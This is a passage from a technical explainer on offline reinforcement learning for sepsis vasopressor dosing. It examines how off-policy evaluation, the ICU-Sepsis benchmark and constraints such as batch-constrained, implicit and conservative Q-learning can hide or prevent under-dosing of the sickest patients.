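A sample this small is unlikely to reveal harm to the sickest patients. If 2 per cent of patients are extremely ill and the policy raises their mortality from 60 to 90 per cent, overall mortality rises by 0.6 percentage points. In a group like Gottesman and colleagues', where 21 per cent of patients died, the standard error of a mortality estimate from 25 patients is about 8 points. Even if all 3,855 patients counted towards the estimate, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, slightly more than the rise in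 mortality. An average over all patients is therefore the wrong measure, even when researchers estimate it well.

Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that can recommend more than one treatment in a state, which gives more patients a non-zero weight. This steadies the estimate but does not supply the missing outcomes. If a policy withholds the drug from half of the severe patients, the estimate for the whole group still comes only from patients who received it.

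### The U-shaped plot

Some researchers, including Raghu and colleagues, avoid these calculations and plot mortality against the difference between the received and recommended doses. The plot is U-shaped if mortality is lowest where the two doses match and rises as they diverge. This shape seems to show that patients do best when clinicians follow the policy.

Gottesman and colleagues drew this plot for their learned policy and got the expected U shape. They got much the same shape for random treatment and for no treatment. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three policies apart.

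The no-treatment curve is the easiest to explain. The recommended dose is always zero, so the difference is just the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive more of the drug and die more often, so mortality rises with the dose. The curve would look this way even if the drug saved many of them.

The random policy gives a similar curve because researchers divide doses into levels and represent each level by a typical dose, and most of these typical doses are small compared with the largest doses in the records. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list the median vasopressor doses in their MIMIC-III data as 0, 0.04, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.90 micrograms per kilogram per minute for levels 0 to 4. If a patient received 2.0, the difference from the recommended dose is between 1.7 and 2.0 whichever of levels 0 to 3 the policy picks, and it falls to 1.1 only if the policy picks level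 4.

Dividing the doses into equal ranges would avoid this, but nearly all patients would fall into the lowest few, leaving very little data for severe cases. Huang and colleagues removed the levels by letting their policy recommend any dose within a safe range. The U shape remained, and the no-treatment policy again produced a similar curve, so the levels cannot be the only cause. Huang and colleagues point out that the policy and clinicians tend to agree on easy cases, in which the patient is fairly well and needs little or no drug.

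This plot can even make an under-dosing policy look good. If the policy recommends no vasopressor for patients in severe shock, the plot places them far from the recommended dose because clinicians gave them a lot. Many of them die, and their deaths look like the result of ignoring the policy. Splitting the plot by severity, as Raghu and colleagues did, helps because it removes some of the difference in severity between the patients being compared.

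### Scoring a policy with estimated outcomes

The *direct method* keeps every patient. It trains a model to estimate Q-values, looks up the value of the treatment that the policy recommends in each patient's first recorded state, and averages the results:

$$\hat{V}_{DM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat{Q}\big(s_0^{(n)}, \pi(s_0^{(n)})\big)$$

One common way to obtain these values is *fitted Q-evaluation*. It resembles the training method described earlier, but it estimates the value of one fixed policy instead of searching for the best one. For each recorded step, it moves the estimate for the recorded treatment towards

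$$r + \gamma\, \hat{Q}\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the treatment the policy recommends in the next state. The formula does not take the maximum over all 25 treatments, so it avoids one source of overestimation. But it still needs a value for whatever the policy recommends, including treatments that no similar patient received.

In the earlier example, an additive network estimated the value of zero dose for severe patients at 1.5, when the true value was −12, so the policy recommended zero dose. A second network of the same kind, trained on the same records to evaluate that policy, would also estimate 1.5. The evaluation would appear to confirm the policy because it repeats the error that led to the recommendation.

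Huang and colleagues trained a policy to stay close to clinicians' doses. They evaluated it with the direct method, since importance sampling is impractical when doses can take any value, and repeated the evaluation on 30 random splits of their data. The policy scored about the same as the clinicians and far above random treatment, but giving no treatment scored slightly higher than either the policy or the clinicians. Huang and colleagues attribute that result to extrapolation error, which they regard as an unsolved weakness of offline learning.

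The reward used by Huang and colleagues may also have contributed to the no-treatment policy's lead. It depends only on the SOFA score, with no separate term for death, and each one-point rise in the score lowers it by 0.2. Starting norepinephrine can itself add three points, which lowers the reward by 0.6. A policy that never gives the drug avoids this penalty. Huang and colleagues did not test how much each cause contributed to the lead. A reward based on survival alone would separate them.

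Gottesman and colleagues tried a related approach that first builds a model of how patients change from one window to the next. They set the reward at 100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted by 5 per cent per window. They calculated that the clinicians' true value was about 30, and that a policy under which nobody died would score about 50 if stays remained the same length. The learned policy's estimated score under the model was about 70. A policy could reach that score only if every patient survived and stays were about half as long.

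A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's estimate and corrects it with what happened to the patient:

$$\hat{V}_{DR}(s_t) = \hat{V}(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat{V}_{DR}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{Q}(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

The factor $\rho_t$ is the importance-sampling fraction for a single window. If the clinician's treatment differs from the policy's single recommendation, $\rho_t$ is 0 and the correction disappears. Under a zero-dose policy, that happens for every severe patient who received a vasopressor. The estimate for these patients is then just the model's prediction, which is 1.5 in the example. Gottesman and colleagues saw this kind of optimism in their own results, where the learned policy looked better than the clinicians under a weighted doubly robust estimate but not under the version without a model.

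*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* checks whether doubly robust estimates and fitted Q-evaluation agree. They differed by 0.055 with the standard reward, well above the study's limit of 0.02, and by 0.007 with a reward adjusted for differences between patients. A large disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is little evidence that the estimates are right for treatments with little support in the data, because both methods then depend on a model's extrapolation.

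### Policies that ignore the patient

Luo and colleagues tested how often obviously poor policies beat clinicians. They ran 17,550 evaluations on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, covering ten policies, three rewards, nine measures and 13 patient groups. Five of the policies ignored the patient's condition. One gave no drug, another gave the maximum, and a third switched at random between those two. The fourth picked any treatment at random, and the fifth picked treatments at random in proportion to their frequency in the training records.

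The next table shows some of the results. The first two columns of scores use a reward based on NEWS2, a general early-warning score, and values closer to 0 are better. The last column uses a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, and its scores were calculated after adjusting the estimated probabilities of clinicians' treatments. The clinicians' scores are averages of the rewards observed for their patients.

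| Policy | Weighted importance sampling, NEWS2 | Doubly robust, NEWS2 | Weighted importance sampling, survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −4.39 | −4.39 | 61.54 |
| No drug | −4.58 | −1.55 | 84.29 |
| Maximum of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 | −90.47 |
| Random | −3.84 | −0.35 | 86.00 |
| Random, by frequency | −3.78 | −0.30 | 86.87 |

Random treatment scores higher than clinicians in every column. Giving no treatment easily beats clinicians under the survival reward but narrowly loses to them in the first column. In the doubly robust column, every policy scores far above what clinicians achieved, with the maximum dose near the top and no drug last. The errors do not always favour low doses, and an under-dosing policy can look good or bad depending on which reward and estimator the researchers choose.

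The no-drug policy's survival score appears to rest on very little evidence. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a patient who survives to the end of an 18-window record, the longest possible, earns 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.29, which is exactly the policy's score. The estimate therefore probably comes from one surviving patient with a record of that length, or from a few. The policy that switches between no drug and the maximum also scored 84.29, presumably because of the same patient or patients. Each window in which clinicians could have given a drug and did not increases a patient's weight in the estimate, so a long untreated stay can outweigh hundreds of short ones.

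Luo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the denominator of the importance-sampling fraction, which is the probability that clinicians would give a treatment. Researchers don't know the true probability, so they train a model to estimate it. Small probabilities produce large weights, and Luo and colleagues found that their model made its worst errors on small probabilities. Adjusting the probabilities to match observed frequencies, a standard remedy, made the largest weights even larger. Their value model also predicted survival poorly, and its largest errors occurred where it estimated high values.

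A policy could also score well without recommending sensible treatment. An ordinary Q-network scored −3.79 in the first column, the best result for any learned policy. But its agreement with clinicians' treatments was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for a model trained to imitate clinicians. Disagreeing with clinicians does not make a policy wrong, but random treatment scored almost as well as the Q-network.

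Luo and colleagues recommend including such baselines in every study, which takes little effort. If a no-treatment policy scores higher than clinicians, the evaluation cannot be trusted to detect a policy that withholds treatment from the sickest. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the evaluation works, because it could rank "never treat anyone" correctly and still miss a policy that treats everyone except the 2 per cent in the worst shock.

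### What a benchmark does with missing treatments

The simulated benchmark *ICU-Sepsis* specifies what happens after every treatment in every state, so researchers can calculate a policy's survival rate exactly. But its designers had to fill in the outcomes that the hospital records did not contain. Version 2 has 713 states for patients still under treatment and 25 treatments, which makes 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 of them, about three per state, occurred more than 20 times in MIMIC-III, so the designers filled in the other 15,587, or 87 per cent.

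By default, the benchmark gives an unsupported treatment the average effect of the supported ones in the same state, which can be called the *mean rule*. The designers considered sending patients who receive unsupported treatments straight to death, but decided against it because they thought this would be artificial and that algorithms would earn most of their early improvement just by learning to avoid the invented deaths. They regarded unsupported treatments as unavailable, and the mean rule as replacing them with a random choice among the supported ones. The software still offers the *terminate rule*, under which an unsupported treatment leads to death.

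Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) showed how much this choice affects the results in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* Under the mean rule, a policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.780, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782. Under the terminate rule, the random policy's rate falls to 0.008 and the clinicians' to 0.416.

The random policy does well under the mean rule because the benchmark replaces most of its choices with treatments that clinicians commonly gave. The clinicians do badly under the terminate rule because they also sometimes give rare treatments. Only 12 per cent of their decisions are unsupported, but 48 per cent of simulated patients receive at least one such treatment during their stay, and the rule counts all of these patients as dead, even though a rare treatment is not necessarily dangerous.

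The same replacement would hide under-dosing. In the invented severe state, clinicians gave every patient a high dose and 40 per cent survived. If a policy withholds the drug, the mean rule assigns it the average result of the supported treatments, which is also 40 per cent. The benchmark would record no harm, although only 10 per cent of patients would survive without the drug. The terminate rule would record a survival rate of 0, which is too low but much closer to the true rate.

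### Reporting an interval instead of a score

Alif and colleagues propose reporting both figures as the ends of an interval. The lower end needs no assumption about the missing treatments, because no outcome can be worse than death. The upper end needs one, which they call *no hidden benefit*: a rarely given treatment, followed by the rest of the policy, is on average no better than the supported treatments whose results replace it. If that holds, the true survival rate $J(\pi)$ of policy $\pi$ satisfies

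$$J_{\text{term}}(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) \;\le\; J_{\text{mean}}(\pi)$$

where the two outer terms are its survival rates under the terminate and mean rules. Without the assumption, some rare treatments might save everyone who receives them, and the upper end rises to $J_{\text{term}}(\pi) + p_\pi$. Here $p_\pi$ is the probability that a patient receives at least one unsupported treatment. The table shows four of the policies that Alif and colleagues examined.

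| Policy | $p_\pi$ | Lower end | Upper end, no hidden benefit | Upper end, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best using only supported treatments | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Learned policy, third under the mean rule | 0.133 | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 0.476 | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random | 0.989 | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

One policy is certain to beat another if the lower end of its range is above the upper end of the other's. The best supported policy is certain to beat the learned one without any assumption, because its lower end is 0.875 and the learned policy's upper end is 0.838. But the best supported policy is not certain to beat the clinicians, or even random treatment, unless we assume that rare treatments have no hidden benefit. The learned policy ranks third among the 19 policies in this group under the mean rule, yet it is not certain to beat any of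 the others, even with that assumption.

Alif and colleagues then compared 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. Without the assumption, the intervals settled 53.5 per cent of all comparisons, but almost all of these were between two policies that use only supported treatments, so the way the benchmark fills its gaps does not affect them. Where at least one policy may use an unsupported treatment, only 6.6 per cent of comparisons were settled without the assumption, compared with 46.3 per cent with it.

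Many of those additional results are fragile. Alif and colleagues calculated how much hidden benefit would overturn each one, as a share of the largest possible benefit. For half of the results that depended on the assumption, 9 per cent or less was enough to overturn them. For the learned policy in the table, a tenth of the largest possible benefit would raise survival to only about 0.4 percentage points above the upper end.

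They also tested the method on a sepsis simulator for which they knew the true effect of every treatment. When they gave it the true effects of the supported treatments, all 152,237 settled comparisons were correct, including 41,907 that relied on the assumption. Where overlapping intervals left a comparison unsettled, ranking by the mean rule alone was wrong 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.7 per cent for the terminate rule. Unsupported treatments in this simulator are mostly harmful, which favours the terminate rule. In other artificial tests where such treatments were harmless or helpful, the mean rule ranked policies better.

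### Intervals and an under-dosing policy

The assumption of no hidden benefit is fairly plausible for a policy that withholds vasopressors in severe shock, since clinicians probably avoid this option because they expect it to do harm. Under this assumption, survival with withholding in the invented severe state lies between 0 and 40 per cent. Clinicians achieve 40 per cent, so the policy can at best match usual care there. Without the assumption, the interval runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and the policy could be better or worse than usual care. Researchers cannot tell from the records which interval is right.

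An interval for all patients together could still be falsely reassuring. Suppose only 2 per cent of patients ever reach the severe state, and the policy uses supported treatments everywhere else. The interval would then be 0.8 percentage points wide with the assumption and 2 points wide without it. Readers would reasonably conclude that the gaps in the records hardly matter, even though the policy's effect on the sickest patients is almost unknown. To avoid this, researchers would need to report the interval and $p_\pi$ separately for each range of SOFA scores. Alif and colleagues report them only for whole policies.

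Researchers also calculate the intervals as if the effects of supported treatments were known, but they have to estimate those effects from limited data. When Alif and colleagues estimated them from simulated hospital records, 10.6 per cent of settled comparisons on the sepsis simulator were wrong. Most of the errors concerned two policies that used only supported treatments. Statistically valid limits on the estimation error were so wide that no comparisons could be settled.

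*ICU-Sepsis* reports a related problem with lowering the minimum count for a supported treatment from 20 to 5, the value used for the AI Clinician. The change raised the best possible survival rate from 88 to 96 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the hospital data, and more than doubled the average stay under the best policy. The paper suggests that this policy may have exploited rare treatments that had worked by luck. Such treatments count as supported at the lower threshold, so an interval would show no uncertainty about them.

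An interval also doesn't reveal when the data wrongly treat patients as alike. *ICU-Sepsis* groups patients into clusters, and a cluster of mostly severe patients may include more than 20 windows from less sick people who needed no vasopressor. Zero dose would then count as supported for the whole cluster, with a misleadingly good survival rate and an interval of zero width. The core problem with using such records, according to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), is that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture. When Alif and colleagues hid whether simulated patients had diabetes, 43.7 per cent of settled comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5 per cent when it was recorded.

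Some checks do not require an estimate of survival. Researchers can plot recommended doses against severity, or alter a patient's recorded lactate or blood pressure and see whether the recommended dose changes. A clinician can recognise a zero dose at a SOFA score of 18 as suspicious without knowing the policy's overall value.

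## Does penalising or forbidding rarely logged doses fix it?

Penalising or forbidding rarely logged doses can stop a policy from recommending little or no vasopressor to the sickest patients. Kaushik et al. and Huang et al. each restrained a policy this way, and both policies recommended higher doses at higher SOFA scores. But the restraints work by keeping the policy close to what clinicians did, so the higher doses are not evidence that patients would do better. Under some of these methods, a policy can also still recommend an untried zero dose.

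### Forbidding doses below a count

The simplest rule allows a treatment only if clinicians gave it in that state at least a minimum number of times:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a:\,N(s,a)\,\ge\,N_{\min}} Q(s,a)$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times treatment $a$ appears in the records for state $s$, and $N_{\min}$ is the minimum count required. The policy recommends the treatment with the highest Q-value among those that meet this minimum.

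In the invented severe state, all 200 patients received a high vasopressor dose, which had a value of −3. Zero dose, which no patient received, had a higher value of 0 in the table and 1.5 in the additive network. The rule against rarely logged doses removes zero dose before the policy compares values, so the policy recommends the high dose. Training must apply the same rule to the maximum in the Bellman equation, or the false value of zero dose will still distort earlier decisions.

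The *ICU-Sepsis* benchmark removes states in which no treatment was logged often enough to meet the minimum. A policy in clinical use needs a fallback for patients in those states, because a hospital still has to treat them.

One option is to fall back on clinicians' usual behaviour. Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, did this for 78 children on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body when the heart or lungs fail. For each of four settings, such as blood flow, their policy chooses every hour whether to raise it, lower it or leave it alone. They grouped similar hours into clusters, counted clinicians' choices in each cluster, and tried minimums of 5, 10 and 15. Choices that reach the minimum compete on Q-value. A choice that falls short keeps the probability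 with which clinicians made it. The value of the next state is then

$$V(s') = \sum_{a \in U} \pi_b(a \mid s')\,Q(s',a) \;+\; \Big(\sum_{a \in S} \pi_b(a \mid s')\Big)\max_{a \in S} Q(s',a)$$

where $S$ and $U$ are the supported and unsupported choices and $\pi_b$ is the estimated clinician policy. Suppose that 3 of the 200 severe patients had gone without a vasopressor and the minimum was 5. This policy would withhold the drug with a probability of 1.5 per cent, as clinicians did, whether those three patients lived or died. A lucky survivor could no longer make withholding the recommended treatment.

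Both the ECMO study and the sepsis benchmark count time steps instead of patients. In the ECMO study, a choice needs five logged hours to count as supported, and all five could come from one child. In the sepsis records, a dying patient may contribute two or three windows at zero dose after clinicians stop the vasopressor, so two such patients could be enough to reach a threshold of five and lift the ban. Counting different patients would be a stricter test and no harder to apply.

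### Batch-constrained Q-learning

When every patient's measurements are unique, researchers need an estimated probability in place of a count. Batch-constrained Q-learning first trains a model $G(a \mid s)$ of how likely clinicians are to give each treatment. It then compares each treatment with the most likely one:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a:\; G(a\mid s)\,\ge\,\tau\,\max_{a'} G(a'\mid s)} Q(s,a)$$

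The threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. Fujimoto and colleagues note that 0 gives ordinary Q-learning and 1 gives a policy that imitates the records. If $G$ is accurate, it assigns zero dose a probability of 0 in the severe state, so any threshold above 0 excludes that dose. In a state where 60 per cent of patients receive the top dose and 2 per cent receive none, the ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.033, so a threshold of 0.05 excludes zero dose and one of 0.02 allows it. The same restriction applies to the next treatment during training.

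Sepsis researchers have used this method for years. *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2020) used it to prevent extrapolation to treatments missing from the records. *medR* uses it for both sepsis and mechanical ventilation, and describes it as a common safe method.

Its safety depends on $G$, which is itself an estimate. A network trained mostly on patients who were not given vasopressors may assign a noticeable probability to zero dose in a severe state where no clinician chose it. This reintroduces the extrapolation error that $G$ was meant to prevent.

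Sun and Tang got more stable results by replacing this network with a search for the most similar recorded steps. They set the number of these neighbours at five times the square root of the total number of steps. Their training set held about 12,900 stays averaging 47 hours, which would make roughly 150,000 four-hour steps and 1,900 neighbours. If 1 per cent of those steps came from patients with a SOFA score above 15, there would be only 1,500 of them, so a very sick patient's neighbours would have to include several hundred steps from less sick people. Many of those people may have received no vasopressor. On this rough calculation, a zero dose could pass the threshold for the patients who most need the restriction.

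The threshold can also lower the dose by excluding vasopressors, even when many patients receive them. Suppose that in a moderately severe state, 60 per cent of patients receive no vasopressor, and half of those receive the same amount of fluid. The most common of the 25 treatments then has a probability of 30 per cent. The other 40 per cent of patients receive a vasopressor, but in many different combinations of vasopressor dose and fluid, each with a probability of at most 5 per cent. With a threshold of 0.3, a treatment needs at least 0.3 times the probability of the most common one, or 9 per cent, so the policy cannot recommend any vasopressor.

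Sun and Tang found that their policies' doses still differed substantially from clinicians', which they say may limit the policies' usefulness. They compare how often each treatment was chosen overall, which does not show what happened at high SOFA scores. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) makes a similar comparison over its whole test set. Its version of the method adds a value for the fluid and a value for the vasopressor to get the value of a treatment. This helps with unusual combinations of common doses, but not with a vasopressor dose that no similar patient received.

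### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning removes the maximum over treatments from training. It learns a separate value $V(s)$ for each state, using only treatments that appear in the records:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|\omega - \mathbb{1}(z<0)\big|\,z^2\right], \qquad z = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The setting $\omega$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and gives more weight to recorded treatments with above-average values. Suppose that 150 patients in a state received a treatment worth −3 and 50 received one worth 1. The average is −2, but with $\omega$ at 0.8, $V(s)$ settles at about −0.7. As $\omega$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the best value in the records, which is also 1. The Q-values then move towards $r + \gamma V(s')$.

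Every recorded treatment in the severe state is the high dose, so $V$ is −3 for any $\omega$. Implicit Q-learning therefore correctly values A at −2.97 instead of 1.49 in the earlier choice between treatments A and B, and the policy prefers B.

However, the network still produces a Q-value for zero dose in the severe state, and nothing in training corrects it. Whether this matters depends on how researchers turn the values into a policy. They usually train the policy to imitate recorded treatments, with extra weight on those that did better than $V$. Since no severe patient in the records received a zero dose, the policy has no such treatment to imitate. If researchers instead pick the dose with the highest of the 25 Q-values, the original problem returns.

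*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* tried this with a critic, a network that estimates Q-values, trained by implicit Q-learning. When the policy simply chose the treatment with the highest estimated Q-value, its probability of giving the recorded treatment differed from the clinicians' by more than a factor of 20 at 91.8 per cent of recorded steps.

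Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, added a penalty called geometric pessimism to implicit Q-learning. For each recorded combination of state and treatment, Wanjari measured the average distance to the ten most similar combinations in the records, and reduced the reward if that distance was large. The 30 per cent of combinations with the smallest average distances carry no penalty. Because the records do not change, the computer can calculate all the penalties once, before training starts.

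On MIMIC-III, the penalty lowered agreement with clinicians from 68.7 to 64.2 per cent of treatments, but raised it from 75.0 to 86.4 per cent in the last few steps of each stay. Wanjari interprets the increase as robust behaviour at critical moments. But those steps also include the withdrawal of life support, so some of the agreement may come from stopping vasopressors when clinicians did. Wanjari gives no results by SOFA score.

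For the sickest patients, this penalty could even favour a zero dose. Wanjari calculates it only for combinations in the records, so an untried zero dose is never penalised. The recorded treatments of severe patients probably are, because these patients are rare and lie far from their neighbours. A penalty of 1 would lower the value of the high dose from −3 to −4 and leave the value of the zero dose unchanged. The paper's proof does cover untried treatments, but it subtracts the penalty directly from their Q-values, which the algorithm does not do. Any protection against a zero dose must therefore come mainly from implicit Q-learning itself.

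### Letting a critic choose among clinician-like doses

The language-model study restrains the critic by limiting which treatments the system can recommend. A language model learns to predict clinicians' treatments from a text description of the patient's measurements, and at each step it draws eight proposals. The critic makes two estimates of each proposal's value. The system sets aside proposals whose two estimates differ widely, unless this is true of all eight, and recommends the remaining proposal with the highest value. A second language model writes an explanation only after this choice, so the explanation cannot influence the treatment.

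A zero dose can win only if the language model proposes it. If the model gives it a probability $p$, the chance that it appears among the eight proposals is

$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

If the language model has a 1 per cent chance of proposing zero dose each time, the chance that at least one of eight proposals is zero dose is 7.7 per cent. If it has a 5 per cent chance, the figure is 34 per cent. A critic that wrongly ranks zero dose first will choose it whenever it is proposed, so a small error in the language model becomes up to eight times as frequent. The check for disagreement helps only if the critic's two estimates differ, and both could have picked up the same error from the records of healthier patients. The study warns that staying among the model's proposals does not guarantee support in the records.

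In its results for 500 MIMIC-III patients, the policy mostly started vasopressors in patients with low blood pressure and high lactate, and rarely in stable ones, during the first three windows. This pattern is encouraging, but it describes early treatment, not treatment at the highest SOFA scores. The policy's estimated value was 0.88, compared with 0.67 for clinicians, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. But the effective sample size was 1.9 patients, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the models used to calculate it. At a hospital in Beijing, the uncertainty range for the difference between the policy and clinicians included zero.

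When an ordinary network replaced the language model in proposing treatments and the same critic chose among them, the value estimated by fitted Q-evaluation was slightly higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.69. The gain therefore did not come from the language model. The zero-dose problem depends on how well the proposals match clinicians' behaviour in severe states, whichever type of model makes them.

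### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning allows every treatment but penalises high values for those that clinicians did not give. Kaushik and colleagues added the penalty to the double Q-learning loss that Raghu and colleagues had used:

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q_\theta(s,a)} - Q_\theta(s,a_{\text{rec}})\right] + L_{\text{double}}(\theta)$$

Here $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded treatment, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the penalty is large when some other treatment has a much higher Q-value than the recorded one. The next table shows the penalty in the severe state, before multiplying by $\alpha$, when only two doses are available.

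| Value of high dose | Value of zero dose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3.05 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.69 |
| −3 | −12 | 0.0001 |

The recorded deaths and survivals keep the estimated value of the high dose near −3. In a table of Q-values, no record constrains the value of zero dose, so the penalty lowers it below −3 and the policy recommends treatment. Any $\alpha$ above 0 eventually has this effect. But the penalty would lower the value of zero dose in the same way if the drug were useless and most untreated patients would have lived, so the algorithm has not learned that withholding the drug is dangerous.

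The size of $\alpha$ matters for treatments that clinicians gave occasionally. Suppose 10 of the 200 severe patients had received a different treatment and 5 of them survived, which gives that treatment a value of 0. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, its value falls to about −0.8, still better than the usual dose. With $\alpha$ at 1, its value falls to −3.3, below the usual dose at −2.8. Rejecting the treatment may be wise, since 5 survivors out of 10 could easily be luck, but the penalty would lower its value just as much if it were really better.

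The penalty can fail if the network, like the additive one, applies the same difference between doses to every patient. In the invented hospital, 600 of the 1,000 patients received no vasopressor, so the penalty favours zero dose for everyone, including severe patients. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 lowers the estimated value of zero dose in the severe state only from 1.5 to about 1.4. Even an enormous $\alpha$ lowers it only to −2.6, still above the high dose at −3. The method needs a network that can learn a different effect of the drug in severe patients.

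Raghu's network was flexible enough to do so. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, Kaushik and colleagues' version mostly recommended low vasopressor doses up to a SOFA score of 15, as clinicians did, and high doses only above that.

This is the most direct test of the remedy because only the penalty changed, but it is a small one. Kaushik and colleagues do not state how many patients had scores above 15, and they show results for only one value of $\alpha$. They did no off-policy evaluation, which they say is needed before any hospital use. Their only outcome measure is the plot of mortality against dose difference, which also makes a no-treatment policy look good.

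Nambiar and colleagues are more worried about the effect on doses. In their 18,923 sepsis stays, clinicians most often gave the lowest level of both drugs, in 27.1 per cent of windows. They warn that offline methods may copy this pattern and recommend "insufficiently intensive treatments". Their conservative policy matched clinicians in 30.1 per cent of windows with $\alpha$ at 1 and 31.3 per cent with $\alpha$ at 0.1. Always recommending the lowest level of both drugs would have matched about 27 per cent. So the penalty does not guarantee close agreement, and changing its strength had little effect on agreement here. The values of $\alpha$ are not comparable between the two studies, because Nambiar and colleagues used rewards of +1 and −1, while the other study used +15 and −15.

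The two studies need not conflict. If a network can distinguish severe patients from others, the penalty favours the high doses that are common among them; otherwise, it favours the low doses that are common overall. Nambiar and colleagues did not report doses by SOFA score, so it is unclear which happened in their study.

### How often restrained policies still choose rare treatments

Alif and colleagues tested table-based versions of these methods on *ICU-Sepsis*, where a treatment counts as unsupported if it occurs 20 times or fewer. In the table below, the lower survival figure comes from the terminate rule and the higher from the mean rule.

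| Method | Patients who receive an unsupported treatment | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained | 13.3% | 0.705 to 0.802 |
| Conservative | 3.6% | 0.762 to 0.785 |
| Implicit | 1.5% | 0.780 to 0.791 |
| Batch-constrained, with count rule | 0 | 0.803 |
| Implicit, with count rule | 0 | 0.791 |

Batch-constrained Q-learning bans treatments outright, yet it used rare ones most often, probably because it bans them by probability rather than by count. In a state with only ten records, a treatment that appears three times looks fairly common. Adding the count rule fixes this, and patient survival under the resulting policy is at least as high as the original policy achieves under the more favourable assumption.

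The ban appears harmless because of how the benchmark is designed. Alif and colleagues prove that if the benchmark fills its gaps with averages, every policy that uses unsupported treatments has the same survival rate as some policy that uses only supported ones. If the benchmark instead treats unsupported treatments as fatal, they can never improve survival. *ICU-Sepsis* therefore cannot be used to measure how much a ban would reduce survival if a rare dose were better.

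### Penalising distance from the clinician's dose

Because Huang and colleagues' policy can recommend any dose, it needs a second network, $\mu$, alongside the one that estimates Q-values. This second network chooses the dose that maximises

$$Q(s,\mu(s)) - \lambda\,\big(a - \mu(s)\big)^2$$

where $a$ is the clinician's dose and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the Q-network wrongly estimates that value falls steadily as the dose rises, by $k$ for each unit. Setting the derivative to zero gives the recommended dose:

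$$\mu(s) = a - \frac{k}{2\lambda}$$

If the clinician's dose is 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute and $k$ is 1, the recommended dose is 0 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.45 when $\lambda$ is 10. The recommendation depends on how strong the penalty is relative to the error, and researchers do not know how large the error is.

The formula subtracts the same amount from every dose. With a $\lambda$ of 10, that amount is 0.05, so clinicians' doses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 become 0.15, 0.45 and 0.95. The recommended doses rise with severity because the clinicians' doses do, even though the Q-network still assigns the highest value to giving no drug for every patient. This rise therefore doesn't prove that the error has gone.

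Huang and colleagues also compare the policy's next dose with the clinician's current dose, not the clinician's next one. They wanted to avoid plain imitation and to discourage sudden changes, which can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. This protects a patient who is already receiving a vasopressor, but not one whose blood pressure has just collapsed and who has received none so far. That patient's current dose is 0, so if the Q-network favours low doses, the policy recommends 0 however large $\lambda$ is.

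Huang and colleagues trained the policy on data from a cohort of 19,633 MIMIC-III patients. On the test set, its average vasopressor and fluid doses rose with the SOFA score, much like clinicians' doses. It recommended no vasopressor slightly more often than clinicians did and large vasopressor doses less often, while its fluid doses were higher than theirs. Huang and colleagues describe the rising doses as a major difference from earlier policies. But they show no dose curve for the same algorithm without the penalty, so the size of the penalty's effect is unknown.

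They also acknowledge that the penalty constrains only the choice of dose. The Q-network still overestimates the value of minimal treatment, which they call "a significant problem". They suggest using conservative Q-learning to correct these estimates.

### Is agreement with clinicians a good result?

All of these methods push the policy towards the doses clinicians gave, so finding agreement afterwards is little evidence that the recommended doses are right. The conservative penalty is smallest when the recorded treatment has by far the highest value, and the distance penalty is smallest when the recommended and recorded doses are equal. The plots from Kaushik and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues show that the penalties brought recommendations closer to clinicians' doses. If clinicians had been giving the sickest patients too much vasopressor, the restrained policies would probably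 have recommended too much as well.

Nambiar and colleagues' study of type 2 diabetes shows that a strong penalty can preserve clinicians' tendency to undertreat. The study used records of 71,863 patients in Singapore, where clinicians often left treatment unchanged even when long-term blood sugar was above target. Clinicians intensified treatment at 40.3 per cent of visits with high blood sugar. The conservative policy did so at 37.8 per cent of these visits when the penalty's weight, $\alpha$, was 1, and at 57.5 per cent when it was 0.1. Ordinary double Q-learning did so at 97.5 per cent, and agreed with clinicians on only 1.5 per cent of all visits. The weaker penalty allowed some improvement on clinicians' practice without the extreme recommendations of ordinary double Q-learning.

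Forbidding rarely logged doses, as batch-constrained Q-learning does, is stricter than penalising them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this method cannot find the best treatment for a state if that treatment never appears in the records for that state, however many records there are.

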